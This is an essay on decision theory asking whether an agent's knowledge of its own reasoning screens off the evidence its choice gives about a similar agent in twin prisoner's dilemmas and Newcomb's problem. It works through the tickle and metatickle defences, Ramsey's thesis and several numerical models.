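# Does knowing your own reasoning remove the evidence your choice gives about a similar agent?

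## Similar agents, evidence from one's own act, and screening off

One of the older disputes in decision theory concerns two agents that reason alike and cannot affect each other. Each must decide whether to help the other, even though helping would leave it somewhat worse off. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. This favours helping when the two are similar enough, because an agent's decision to help is evidence that the other will decide to help too. According to one reply, the screening-off argument, an agent that already knows the beliefs, desires and decision rule behind its choice learns nothing more about the other from the choice itself, and so loses this reason to help.

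The argument comes from the "tickle defence", which philosophers developed in the early 1980s for puzzles such as one about smoking and cancer. Someone who accepts it in the smoking case may still doubt that it works for two similar agents. Much depends on how similar they are and how much each knows about itself.

### The twin dilemma

The setting is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this shape at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Here cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, which yields the following payoffs (the agent's own comes first):

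| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **The agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers measure everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other, so kindness is not a further reason to cooperate. In either column, the agent does better by exactly 1 if it defects. Game theorists call defection the *dominant* act because it is better whatever the other does. Yet if both players follow this reasoning, they get 0 each when they could have had 2 each.

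In a *twin dilemma*, the players meet once, cannot affect each other, and reason alike. Exact twins reason alike in every respect that bears on the choice. Similar agents reason only partly alike, as two people might if the same teacher taught them to think about such problems.

### Three rules of choice

If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no effect on the second. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, separates an event's influence from the evidence it provides, which usually go together. EDT and its main rival, causal decision theory, disagree about which of the two an agent should count.

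An EDT agent picks the act that has the highest expected value when it conditions its beliefs on performing that act. Let *p* be the probability, by the agent's own lights, that the other cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and let *q* be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. Then:

- expected value of cooperating = 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1
- expected value of defecting = 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*

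The agent cooperates when 3*p* − 1 is greater than 3*q*, or in other words when 3(*p* − *q*) is greater than 1. The quantity *p* − *q* is the *evidential difference*, Δ:

Δ = P(the other cooperates | the agent cooperates) − P(the other cooperates | the agent defects)

So an EDT agent cooperates exactly when 3Δ > 1, that is, when Δ exceeds 1/3. Cooperating has a certain cost of 1, and against that cost the agent sets a rise of Δ in its estimated chance of receiving 3. Some values show how the rule behaves:

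| *p* | *q* | Δ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | The EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | cooperates |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | cooperates |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | cooperates |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | defects |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 2.1 | defects |

The first row describes exact twins. In the last row, the other agent is very likely to cooperate, but the EDT agent still defects because most of that probability remains whichever way the EDT agent acts. Its choice depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, not on how high they are. The definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so it leaves Δ undefined for an agent that gives one of its acts zero probability.

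Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, regardless of what else the act indicates. In a twin dilemma, nothing the agent does affects the other, so a CDT agent uses the same probability *s* that the other cooperates for both acts. Cooperating is worth 3*s* − 1 and defecting is worth 3*s*. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *s*, so a CDT agent always defects, even against an exact twin. It can still recognize the resemblance. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that both theories allow acts to be evidence about the world and differ only over how to evaluate the acts. If Δ is zero, this difference doesn't affect the choice, because *p*, *q* and *s* are then the same number and the EDT agent's calculation is the same as the CDT agent's.

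Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT). On their view, an agent's decision process implements a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent should choose as if it were setting the function's output wherever anyone computes it. An FDT agent facing an exact twin considers how the reasoning they share should end. The agent gets 2 if it ends in cooperation and 0 if it ends in defection, so it cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that return the same sum although neither affects the other. They call the relation between two events that depend on the output of one function *subjunctive dependence*, and they hold that an imperfect match weakens it without removing it. FDT and EDT agents therefore do the same thing when facing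 an exact twin, but Heighn observes in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* that they reason very differently. Only the EDT agent's reason for cooperating depends on its act giving it new evidence about its twin.

### The link to Newcomb's problem

The conflict between evidence and influence became famous through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, but does not cause the money to be there.

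Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. He first reduces Newcomb's problem to three conditions. The agent can take or leave a thousand dollars. Whether it also gets a million is causally independent of what it does now. It gets the million if and only if some potentially predictive process has an outcome that would warrant predicting that it leaves the thousand. Nobody has to make the prediction, and the process may run before, during or after the choice. The best example of such a process is a simulation, which places a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament to see what the replica does. A fellow prisoner is already a rough replica of the agent, because he is another person in the same predicament.

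Lewis calculates how reliable the replica must be for an EDT agent to leave the thousand. He averages the agent's estimates of how likely the replica is to match it if it takes the thousand and if it does not. With *r* for the ratio of the thousand's value to the million's, the agent leaves the thousand if and only if this average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the twin dilemma above, the agent gives up 1 in the hope of 3, so *r* is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3. This rule is equivalent to the earlier rule about Δ, because the average reliability is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + Δ)/2, which exceeds (1 + *r*)/2 exactly when Δ exceeds *r*.

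Lewis would defect no matter how similar the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because his choice doesn't affect what the other prisoner does and he is better off defecting either way. Some philosophers reject his claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle; Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that they differ significantly. The arithmetic still carries over, so if some piece of self-knowledge removes the evidence that a Newcomb choice provides, one has to ask whether it does the same to Δ.

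### Screening off

A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, and nobody supposes that the barometer makes the weather. A drop in air pressure causes both. Hans Reichenbach, who died in 1953 and whose book on such patterns came out three years later, introduced the term for what happens when an observer learns of the drop directly. *K* *screens off* *A* from *B* when, for someone who knows *K*, learning *A* does not change the probability of *B*:

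P(*B* | *A* and *K*) = P(*B* | *K*)

Suppose the pressure drops on one day in five. On those days the barometer falls with probability 0.9 and a storm follows with probability 0.5, independently of each other. On other days the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05, again independently. Someone who sees only the barometer should put the chance of a storm at about 0.36 if it has fallen and about 0.06 if it has not. The difference of 0.30 has the same form as Δ, with the barometer in place of the agent's act and the storm in place of the other agent's. Someone who knows that the pressure has dropped should put the chance of a storm at 0.5 in both cases, so the difference is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) makes the same point with a faulty instrument. If the pressure drops and the mercury sticks, a storm is exactly as likely as it would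 have been with a working barometer. Barometer falls and storms are still correlated over many days, but the barometer gives no further evidence about storms to someone who already knows the pressure.

The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds two qualifications. First, when two events have two separate common causes, an observer who knows about only one of them should still expect a correlation from the other, because only the two causes together screen off the events from each other. Second, it is disputable whether every common cause screens off its effects, even when the observer knows the cause completely. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. Given that the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant occur together with probability 0.8, but screening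 off would require 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Still, the example shows that "they have a common cause" and "the common cause screens them off" are different claims, and that the second needs its own argument.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The best-known use of screening off in decision theory answers an objection to EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, crediting Brian Skyrms, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. An EDT agent seems to have to abstain. If smoking raised its probability of having the lesion by only 0.002, its probability of cancer would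 rise by 0.00196. That would reduce expected value by 1,960, nearly twice what smoking is worth. Schwarz remarks in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone thinks abstaining is bad advice.

The tickle defence starts from the assumption that the lesion causes people to smoke by producing an urge, which a smoker can notice before she acts on it. In the simplest case, everyone with the lesion feels the urge and nobody else does. Whether or not she smokes, a woman then puts her chance of cancer at 0.99 if she feels the urge and 0.01 if she doesn't. Once she knows whether she has the urge, smoking gives her pleasure but no further evidence about cancer, so the EDT agent smokes after all. Schwarz reports that Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, endorses this reply.

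A *tickle*, as the term is now usually used, is any sign an agent can notice in itself before acting that reveals the common cause. Huttegger applies the idea to Newcomb's problem by imagining a player who feels a literal tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice of boxes gives her no further evidence about the money, so under EDT she takes both.

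The reply assumes that the lesion leads to smoking only through the urge, and that the smoker can recognise that urge. If the lesion also made her reach for the packet absent-mindedly, in a way she couldn't feel, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion even after she had taken her urges into account. Both assumptions are fairly easy to accept for an ordinary craving.

### Why similar agents are the harder case

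They are much harder to grant for twins. Two prisoners act alike because they reason alike, and a way of reasoning is harder to notice than a craving. The smoker can notice her urge, take it into account, and then decide, but an agent in a twin dilemma has to decide using the same reasoning it would need to inspect. Ellery Eells proposed that the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires can serve as a general tickle, or *metatickle*, and the screening-off argument for twins depends on some such proposal.

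Agents may also be only partly similar, and for more than one reason. Lewis notes that partners can be alike because both are rational or, equally, because both are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. An agent might see its good reasons clearly but miss a quirk it shares with the other agent. It would then know only one of two common causes, and some of the correlation would remain. The amount matters because an EDT agent's choice flips when Δ is 1/3. An agent whose introspection lowers Δ from 0.6 to 0.4 still cooperates, but it would defect if Δ fell to 0.3.

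Finally, the two cases differ in what a defender of EDT gains from screening off. In the smoker's case, it saves the theory from a verdict that almost nobody wants. But many people find EDT attractive because it tells exact twins to cooperate, and two EDT agents who know themselves well enough to bring Δ to zero will both defect and get 0 instead of 2. This doesn't make the argument invalid, but it gives an evidentialist who relied on the tickle to justify smoking a motive to look for a difference between the two cases.

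## The argument that self-knowledge removes the correlation

An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to cooperate with a twin has to deny some step of the argument for twins without giving up the reply about smoking. In full, the argument for twins runs as follows:

1. The agent's act and the other's act are correlated only through common causes.
2. Those causes influence the agent's act only through its considerations *K*, meaning the beliefs, desires and rule of choice from which it decides.
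3. The agent knows *K* before it chooses.
4. So, given *K*, the agent's act tells it nothing more about what the other will do.
5. So Δ is zero, and an EDT agent defects.

Step 4 takes a little probability theory. Let *A* be the agent's act, *B* the other's cooperating, and *c* any one of the possible states of the common causes, such as a particular upbringing or a particular teacher. For an agent that knows *K*, the probability of *B* given *A* is an average over those states:

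P(*B* | *A*, *K*) = Σ P(*B* | *A*, *K*, *c*) × P(*c* | *A*, *K*)

The act *A* occurs in both factors on the right. By premise 1, someone who already knew *c* would learn nothing about *B* from *A*, so *A* drops out of the first factor. By premise 2, the causes affect the act only through *K*, so someone who already knew *K* would learn nothing more about *c* from *A*, and *A* drops out of the second factor too. The remaining average equals P(*B* | *K*). The agent therefore gives the other agent the same probability of cooperating whichever act it considers, so *p* equals *q*.

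The agent does not have to know what state the common causes are in. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it feel an urge to smoke. A woman who feels the urge is still unsure whether she has the lesion, but if the lesion affects smoking only through the urge, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about it. *K* can also be excellent evidence about the other agent. An agent that finds itself strongly inclined to cooperate can infer that its twin probably is too, but it can't add to that evidence by cooperating.

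The derivation also assumes that the common causes together screen off their effects from each other. This assumption fails in Cartwright's imaginary factory. If the two agents' acts were correlated the way her chemical and pollutant are, *A* would stay in the first factor even though the acts had no other source of correlation. Eells made this assumption in 1982, but he and Sober defended EDT without it in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), arguing that the defence depends on the nature of rational deliberation, not causation.

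### Eells's metatickle

Eells first published the argument in 1981 and then developed it in a book, *Rational Decision and Causality*. There he maintained that EDT gives the same prescriptions as dominance reasoning and CDT, both in the supposed counterexamples and in general. In the passage Huttegger quotes from the book, Eells makes two assumptions about an act that indicates a common cause. The first is that the cause leads a rational person to perform the act by giving him beliefs and desires according to which the act is best. The second is that the person believes the cause works this way.

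The argument needs the agent to believe that only its beliefs and desires move it, because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is confident of this and knows its beliefs and desires would see no further evidence in its act, even if it were wrong about its psychology. An agent that fits premise 2 but doubts that it does would still get some evidence from its act.

Every influence on a rational choice seems to act through *K*. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), which argues against Eells that CDT is not superfluous, lists as the first key idea of Eells's defence that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that the agent knows this. On this view, it doesn't matter how remote the common cause is. The forum post *Is EDT correct* imagines a law of physics that affects both the number of planets in the universe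 and whether an agent decides to chew gum. The law would affect the decision through evolution, which would shape the agent's values and impulses. Once the agent takes into account what it knows about its own thinking, its decision should no longer be correlated with the number of planets.

Premise 3 also has some support. An agent would feel a literal tickle in the finger only by luck, but Eells held that a sophisticated decision maker always has a metatickle available. According to Huttegger, this is because anyone guided by a decision theory must have access to the probabilities and utilities needed to calculate expected values. I don't think this shows that the agent knows all of *K*. People often act on a desire whose strength they couldn't report, and Lewis doubted that a partly rational agent could always tell the strengths of its beliefs and desires before acting.

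Eells did not say clearly whether the relevant beliefs and desires are those an agent starts with or those it has after thinking the problem through. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a version that uses the later ones. The agent calculates the expected value of each act, leans towards one, and recalculates in view of that leaning, repeating this until nothing changes. Eells maintained that by then the agent's acts would be evidence only about what it believes they can influence, though Brian Skyrms argued that such a process can stop too soon. In the abstract of a 1984 paper listed on PhilArchive, Eells discusses three kinds of metatickle defence and grants that each has weaknesses, though one seems to him stronger than the others.

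### Jeffrey's prisoners

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Sobel takes from him, two prisoners get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each prisoner thinks it 80% likely that the other will do as he does. He expects 2.8 years if he stays silent and 3.2 if he confesses, so EDT tells him to stay silent, which Jeffrey thought was bad advice.

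In "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981), Jeffrey answers that a person acts on the beliefs and desires he has when he finishes deliberating, which may differ from those he began with. By then, Jeffrey wrote in a passage that Huttegger quotes, the prisoner knows his own decision, and so knows "nearly as much" about the other's choice as he will once he has acted. Confessing or staying silent then gives him scarcely any further evidence about that choice, and confessing gets him a shorter sentence whatever the other does. The word "nearly" allows for the possibility that the prisoner fails to do what he has decided to do.

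Huttegger observes that this version has the advantage of not needing the story about common causes, but Jeffrey's remark establishes less than premise 3 requires. A prisoner who has decided to stay silent learns little about his partner from then staying silent, because he already learned most of it from the decision. But while he is still deliberating, he can ask which decision would be better news, and deciding to stay silent may still be much better news than deciding to confess. To rule this out, one has to return to Eells and claim that what the prisoner knew beforehand already screened off both the decision and the act from the partner's choice. Jeffrey instead proposed for a time that agents should choose only ratifiable acts, which are those that still look best on the supposition that one has finally decided to perform them.

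### Two types of agent

A small model shows how much difference self-knowledge can make. Two agents share one of two equally likely types. Each agent cooperates with probability 0.9 if they are the first type and 0.1 if they are the second. Given their type, the agents' acts are independent. The payoffs are the same as in the twin dilemma above.

Take an agent that doesn't know its type. Its cooperating would raise the probability of the first type from 0.5 to 0.9, and its defecting would lower that probability to 0.1. So:

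- *p* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- *q* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
- Δ = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64

This is well above the threshold of 1/3, and an EDT agent cooperates. If it learns its type before choosing, *p* and *q* become equal:

| What the agent knows | *p* | *q* | Δ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | The EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not its type | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.54 | cooperates |
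| It is of the first type | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | defects |
| It is of the second type | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | defects |

An agent that learns it is of the first type gets very good news, since the other agent will cooperate nine times out of ten. It still defects, because it already has this news and cooperating would only lower its payoff by 1.

Sobel, a critic of the tickle defence, points out that independence alone does not always bring EDT into line with CDT. His example is a man at the cinema who badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The man also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be a nearly certain sign of popcorn, so under EDT he should go. As he deliberates, he becomes convinced that he will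 go, and therefore that there is popcorn. His going may well then provide no further evidence, but it still looks best to him because he now expects to find popcorn. Sobel thinks he should stay in his seat, since he began with good reason to believe there was none.

The example counts against Eells's claim that the theories generally agree, but not against the step from 4 to 5. Whether the man should go depends on how likely the popcorn is, so it matters that his deliberation has changed that probability. In the twin dilemma, deliberation may change the agent's estimate of how likely the twin is to cooperate, but defecting is better by 1 whatever that estimate is.

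### Agents who accept the argument

One objection to the model is that its rates can't describe agents who apply the argument. If every informed, rational agent defects, an agent of the first type that knows its type can't have a 0.9 probability of cooperating. The rates must therefore describe agents who don't know their type, or who know it and don't apply the argument. If an agent and its counterpart both apply the argument, the agent can't conclude from being of the first type that the other will probably cooperate. Their choices may never have had the correlation of 0.64 that self-knowledge is supposed to remove.

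The same observation is harmless in the smoking case. The statistics there come mostly from people who have never heard of the tickle defence, and if informed people are equally likely to smoke with or without the lesion, then smoking is no evidence of the lesion among them. The lesion causes cancer at the same rate however people reason about smoking. In a twin dilemma, the agent wants to predict an act that itself results from reasoning, so a change in how such agents reason alters both of the acts whose correlation is in dispute.

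The best reply is that the argument never needed the rates. Either an informed agent's type still influences its act or it does not. If it does, knowing the type screens off one act from the other, as in the model. If it does not, agents of both types cooperate at the same rate and there is no correlation to screen off. A formula for Δ makes this second possibility exact. For two equally likely types that cooperate at rates *a* and *b*, with average *m*, an agent ignorant of its type has

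Δ = (*a* − *b*)² / 4*m*(1 − *m*)

With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, Δ is 0.64. If agents of the first type come to cooperate only half the time, Δ drops to about 0.19, which is already too low for an EDT agent to cooperate. If agents of both types cooperate only through rare slips, at a rate of 0.02, Δ is zero. (Without any slips, *m* is zero and Δ is undefined.) The agent may have badly misjudged how likely the other is to cooperate, but this doesn't affect its choice, because defecting is dominant.

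I think this reply succeeds only if type is all that the agents have in common.

Suppose instead that the types differ over the screening-off argument itself. Pairs of the first type will find a flaw in it and mostly cooperate, while pairs of the second type will accept it and mostly defect. Cooperation rates of 0.9 and 0.1 are then possible even for agents who fully know their beliefs and desires. For an agent still weighing the argument, Δ is again 0.64. Learning its type would bring Δ to zero, but to do that the agent would have to learn whether it will accept an argument it is still assessing.

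A defender can answer that *K* includes the rule of choice. An agent that knows it follows EDT, knows its beliefs and desires, and never misapplies its rule has nothing left to learn about its type. Premise 2 is true of this agent, but almost by definition, since a cause could affect its choice other than through *K* only by making it misapply its rule, which by assumption it never does. For agents who try to follow EDT but sometimes make mistakes, premise 2 is a factual claim. It is doubtful because having the same teacher, for example, may give two people the same tendency to make a mistake as easily as the same belief.

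Huttegger partly defends the premise. In his terms, an agent acts *with integrity* if it chooses purely on the basis of its probabilities, its utilities and a decision rule it regards as correct. He grants that believing hidden factors also influence one's choices is not obviously irrational. But he thinks an agent with this belief is divided, because it regards itself partly as an observer would and not as someone acting on its reasons. This description fits a person who reaches for a cigarette without deciding to, but it fits similar agents less well, because their shared tendency to find a certain argument convincing is part of how they reason, and they can act on their reasons while having it.

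Arif Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for smoking but rejects it for some prisoner's dilemmas, on roughly these grounds. In chapter 4 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he defends EDT in cases like smoking using assumptions much like premises 2 and 3, but his assumptions concern only the agent's beliefs and desires before the decision. He argues that two prisoners may also resemble each other in how they reason or in how they carry out decisions. At Lewis's stakes of a thousand dollars against a million, even a slight resemblance of this kind is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating by leaving the thousand, and Ahmed accepts that recommendation. An evidentialist who follows him can therefore smoke and still cooperate on principled grounds, provided that the agents are alike in some respect that their beliefs and desires do not capture.

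### The same argument in Newcomb's problem

Eells's reasoning applies almost unchanged to Newcomb's problem. The predictor must have detected something in the agent that leads to its choice. If this affects the choice only through *K*, and the agent knows *K*, its choice is no further evidence about the opaque box. In Huttegger's figures, the predictor is right nine times out of ten. An EDT agent that doesn't know *K* values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, so it takes one. An agent that knows *K* gives the million the same probability whichever option it chooses, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, and it takes both.

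Evidentialists disagree about whether to welcome this. Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to agree with CDT, so that they could keep a theory that makes no use of causal notions and still get what they considered the right answers. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that familiar decisions can't settle the dispute because the two theories agree about them, and he rejects the causal approach partly because it is more complex. Anyone who prefers EDT for its simplicity and also wants to take both boxes has good reason to hope that Eells was right. Other evidentialists think that taking one box is correct and that EDT's great merit is that it recommends doing so. Sobel calls their response stonewalling and gives it the motto "Just one box for me, thank you." The argument is unwelcome to them because, if the predictor foresees that informed EDT agents take both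 boxes, those agents leave with only $1,000 each.

Some philosophers who accept this reasoning conclude that EDT and CDT don't conflict in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow attributes this view to José Luis Bermúdez. In Gallow's version of the puzzle, you already hold a sealed cheque and may give £1,000 to the evil genius who wrote it. She wrote it for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't, and she is right 60% of the time. Going by those odds alone, an EDT agent expects to end up with £599,400 if it pays and £400,600 if it doesn't. Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases you can get all the readily available information about her prediction before you choose, so paying would give you no new information and EDT would advise you to keep your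 money. But the genius in Gallow's story based her prediction on a brain scan from several years ago, which may have picked up something about how you decide that you couldn't discover by reflecting on your beliefs and desires now.

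## What remains when self-knowledge is incomplete

The old brain scan in Gallow's story may have picked up an influence on the choice from outside the agent's considerations *K*, contrary to premise 2 of the argument for twins, or some part of *K* that the agent can't discover by reflection, contrary to premise 3. In either case, paying the genius is still some evidence about the cheque. Most people are probably in this position to some degree, so it matters how much of Δ remains when an agent knows itself fairly well but not completely, and whether that is enough to change what it should do.

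### Lewis's partly rational agent

Lewis raised the problem in a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes. He grants that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent may well face a "moderate" Newcomb problem, either because something besides his beliefs and desires influences his choices or because he can't quite tell how strong they are before he acts.

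Two sisters in a twin dilemma may both have a stubborn streak from their upbringing, which makes them defect without altering what they believe or want. Premise 2 then fails, and even a sister who has correctly listed all her beliefs and desires would learn from defecting that she probably has the streak and that her sister probably does too. Or their upbringing may have given them both a strong desire for approval. This desire belongs to *K*, so premise 2 can hold, but premise 3 fails if neither sister knows how strong the desire is. A sister who gives way to it and cooperates learns something about its strength in herself, and therefore in her sister.

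In both versions, what keeps Δ above zero is her suspicion that she might be missing something, whether or not she really is.

Lewis asked whether the partly rational agent's methods of decision would lead him to the right choice, and he thought that EDT would lead him to the wrong one. He was not trying to defend cooperation. An evidentialist who wants to cooperate with a similar agent can accept everything Lewis says about the evidence but draw the opposite conclusion about how to act.

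### Huttegger's defence of the ideal agent

Huttegger answers that one could make a similar complaint about any normative decision theory. A CDT agent needs probabilities for hypotheses about what causes what, and a less than ideal agent may find it too hard to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. The general point is fair, but it doesn't help much in the twin dilemma. A CDT agent that knows it can't affect its twin will defect whatever else it gets wrong. An EDT agent may cooperate or defect depending on how well it knows itself, so imperfect self-knowledge can still make the two theories disagree.

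Huttegger's main reply is about method. He treats a decision theory as a formal structure that gives recommendations whether or not anyone can follow them, and he wants to compare EDT and CDT in their best versions. He considers the extent of actual people's access to their own probabilities and utilities an important but separate question.

He also thinks that this access is less demanding than it sounds. He cites Robert Stalnaker's remark, in a discussion of game theory, that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. A sister who couldn't say how much she wants approval may still have an accurate unconscious estimate. This estimate would help if it shaped the conditional probabilities she acts on. If she calculates expected values only from what she can report, the estimate doesn't affect them and Δ stays above zero.

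Some agents will still find evidence in their acts even after reflecting as much as they can. Such an agent can't see itself as acting with integrity, which for Huttegger means acting purely on its reasons. It must also believe that someone who knew more about how it decides could exploit it, so it doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent. Huttegger thinks a CDT agent can be in the same position. It takes both boxes because it ignores the correlation, but it also believes that something besides its reasons helps determine its choice. He concludes that it "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

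This mostly changes Lewis's question rather than answering it. Lewis asked what a partly rational agent should do, while Huttegger asks whether EDT and CDT agree when a well-informed agent uses them. Both can be right, and Huttegger concludes only that the theories agree for agents who act with integrity and may disagree for others. An actual agent deciding whether to help another has to use the Δ it has, even if a better-informed version of that agent would have a Δ of zero.

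Someone might object that the agent should defer to its better-informed self. In the two-type model, an EDT agent that learns its type defects whichever type it is. It can work this out in advance so, the objection goes, it should defect without waiting to learn its type. The evidentialist's reply is that this reasoning is safe only when the act is not itself evidence about the agent's type. An agent that doesn't know its type gives the first type, which is the better news, a probability of 0.9 if it cooperates and only 0.1 if it defects. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected value when the agent averages over the two types. A causalist will say that both averages should use the same weights because the act doesn't affect the agent's type. This dispute is about whether evidence of this kind should count at all, rather than about self-knowledge.

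### Ramsey's thesis

Frank Ramsey suggested a way to reach independence without introspection. In a 1929 passage that Huttegger also quotes, he held that any choice we might make now is irrelevant, for us, to every past event. Other people, and we ourselves later, may treat the choice as a sign of the past, but for us now "what we do affects only the probability of the future." According to *Ramsey's thesis*, an agent that regards an act as under its control should not treat the act as evidence about what has already happened.

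In Newcomb's problem this settles the matter at once, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. The twin dilemma takes one more step, since the other agent may act at the same time or later. Let *A* again be the agent's act, *B* the other's cooperating, and *c* a possible state of their common causes. Then:

P(*B* | *A*) = Σ P(*B* | *A*, *c*) × P(*c* | *A*)

*A* drops out of the first factor by premise 1 and the assumption that the common causes screen off their effects. If the common causes lie in the past, Ramsey's thesis removes *A* from the second factor. This leaves P(*B*), so Δ is zero. The derivation doesn't use premises 2 or 3, and it applies to Lewis's partly rational agent as much as to Eells's ideal one.

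Ramsey's thesis has a drawback in the two-type model. Under the thesis, an agent that doesn't know its type and hasn't yet acted gives the other agent a 0.5 chance of cooperating, whichever act it considers. Once it has acted, it may treat its choice as evidence like any other, and its estimate then moves to 0.82 if it cooperated or 0.18 if it defected. The agent can foresee both estimates and expects to have good grounds for whichever one it ends up with, so it needs a reason to set them aside while it is choosing. A follower of Ramsey can say that someone who is deciding what to do can't also treat the decision as evidence. An evidentialist has little reason to accept this, because in EDT an act's value depends on what the agent would believe on learning that it had performed the act.

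Huttegger regards his proposal as more modest than one based on Ramsey's thesis, because he limits the claim that an agent's acts give it no evidence about the past to cases where the agent acts with integrity and has learned all it can about its own attitudes.

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Huw Price (2011) gives the agent's standpoint a role in causation itself. He proposes that part of what makes something causation is that beliefs about it constrain the conditional probabilities EDT needs. His model is Lewis's account of chance, on which something counts as chance only if knowledge of it could constrain a rational person's confidence. Price therefore describes EDT and CDT as "subjective and objective faces of the same practical coin."

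Price agrees with the causalists about realistic Newcomb problems and thinks evidentialists should too. In the most "supernatural" versions, he recommends taking one box. He says causation is strange in these cases, while others say that evidence and causation diverge. He expects experts on both sides to suspect a verbal trick, since redefining "causation" can't make an irrational act rational. For similar agents, much would depend on which kind of case they face. Two people who had the same teacher look like a realistic case, and if so, they should both defect. An exact replica of the agent is harder to classify.

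### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Extending the two-type model shows how much of Δ is left for an agent that does treat its acts as evidence but knows itself imperfectly. The two types still cooperate at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, but one of the agents now gets a signal of its type, perhaps a warm feeling towards the other. The signal is right with probability *t* and, given the type, carries no further information about what either agent will do.

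Suppose the signal points to the first type. The agent now gives that type probability *t*, so each of the two agents has the same chance *m* of cooperating:

- *m* = 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) = 0.1 + 0.8*t*
- P(both cooperate) = 0.81*t* + 0.01(1 − *t*) = 0.01 + 0.8*t*

To find *p*, one divides the probability that both cooperate by *m*. To find *q*, one divides the probability that only the other cooperates by 1 − *m*. Subtracting *q* from *p* gives:

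Δ = (P(both cooperate) − *m*²) / *m*(1 − *m*)

Let *x* stand for 0.64*t*(1 − *t*). The numerator simplifies to *x* and the denominator to 0.09 + *x*, so:

Δ = *x* / (0.09 + *x*)

A signal that points to the second type swaps *t* and 1 − *t*, which leaves *x* and Δ unchanged. The table gives rounded values for a signal that points to the first type:

| How often the signal is right (*t*) | *p* | *q* | Δ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | The EDT agent |
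|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.54 | cooperates |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 1.04 | cooperates |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.67 | 1.50 | cooperates |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 1.93 | defects |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 1.70 | 2.50 | defects |
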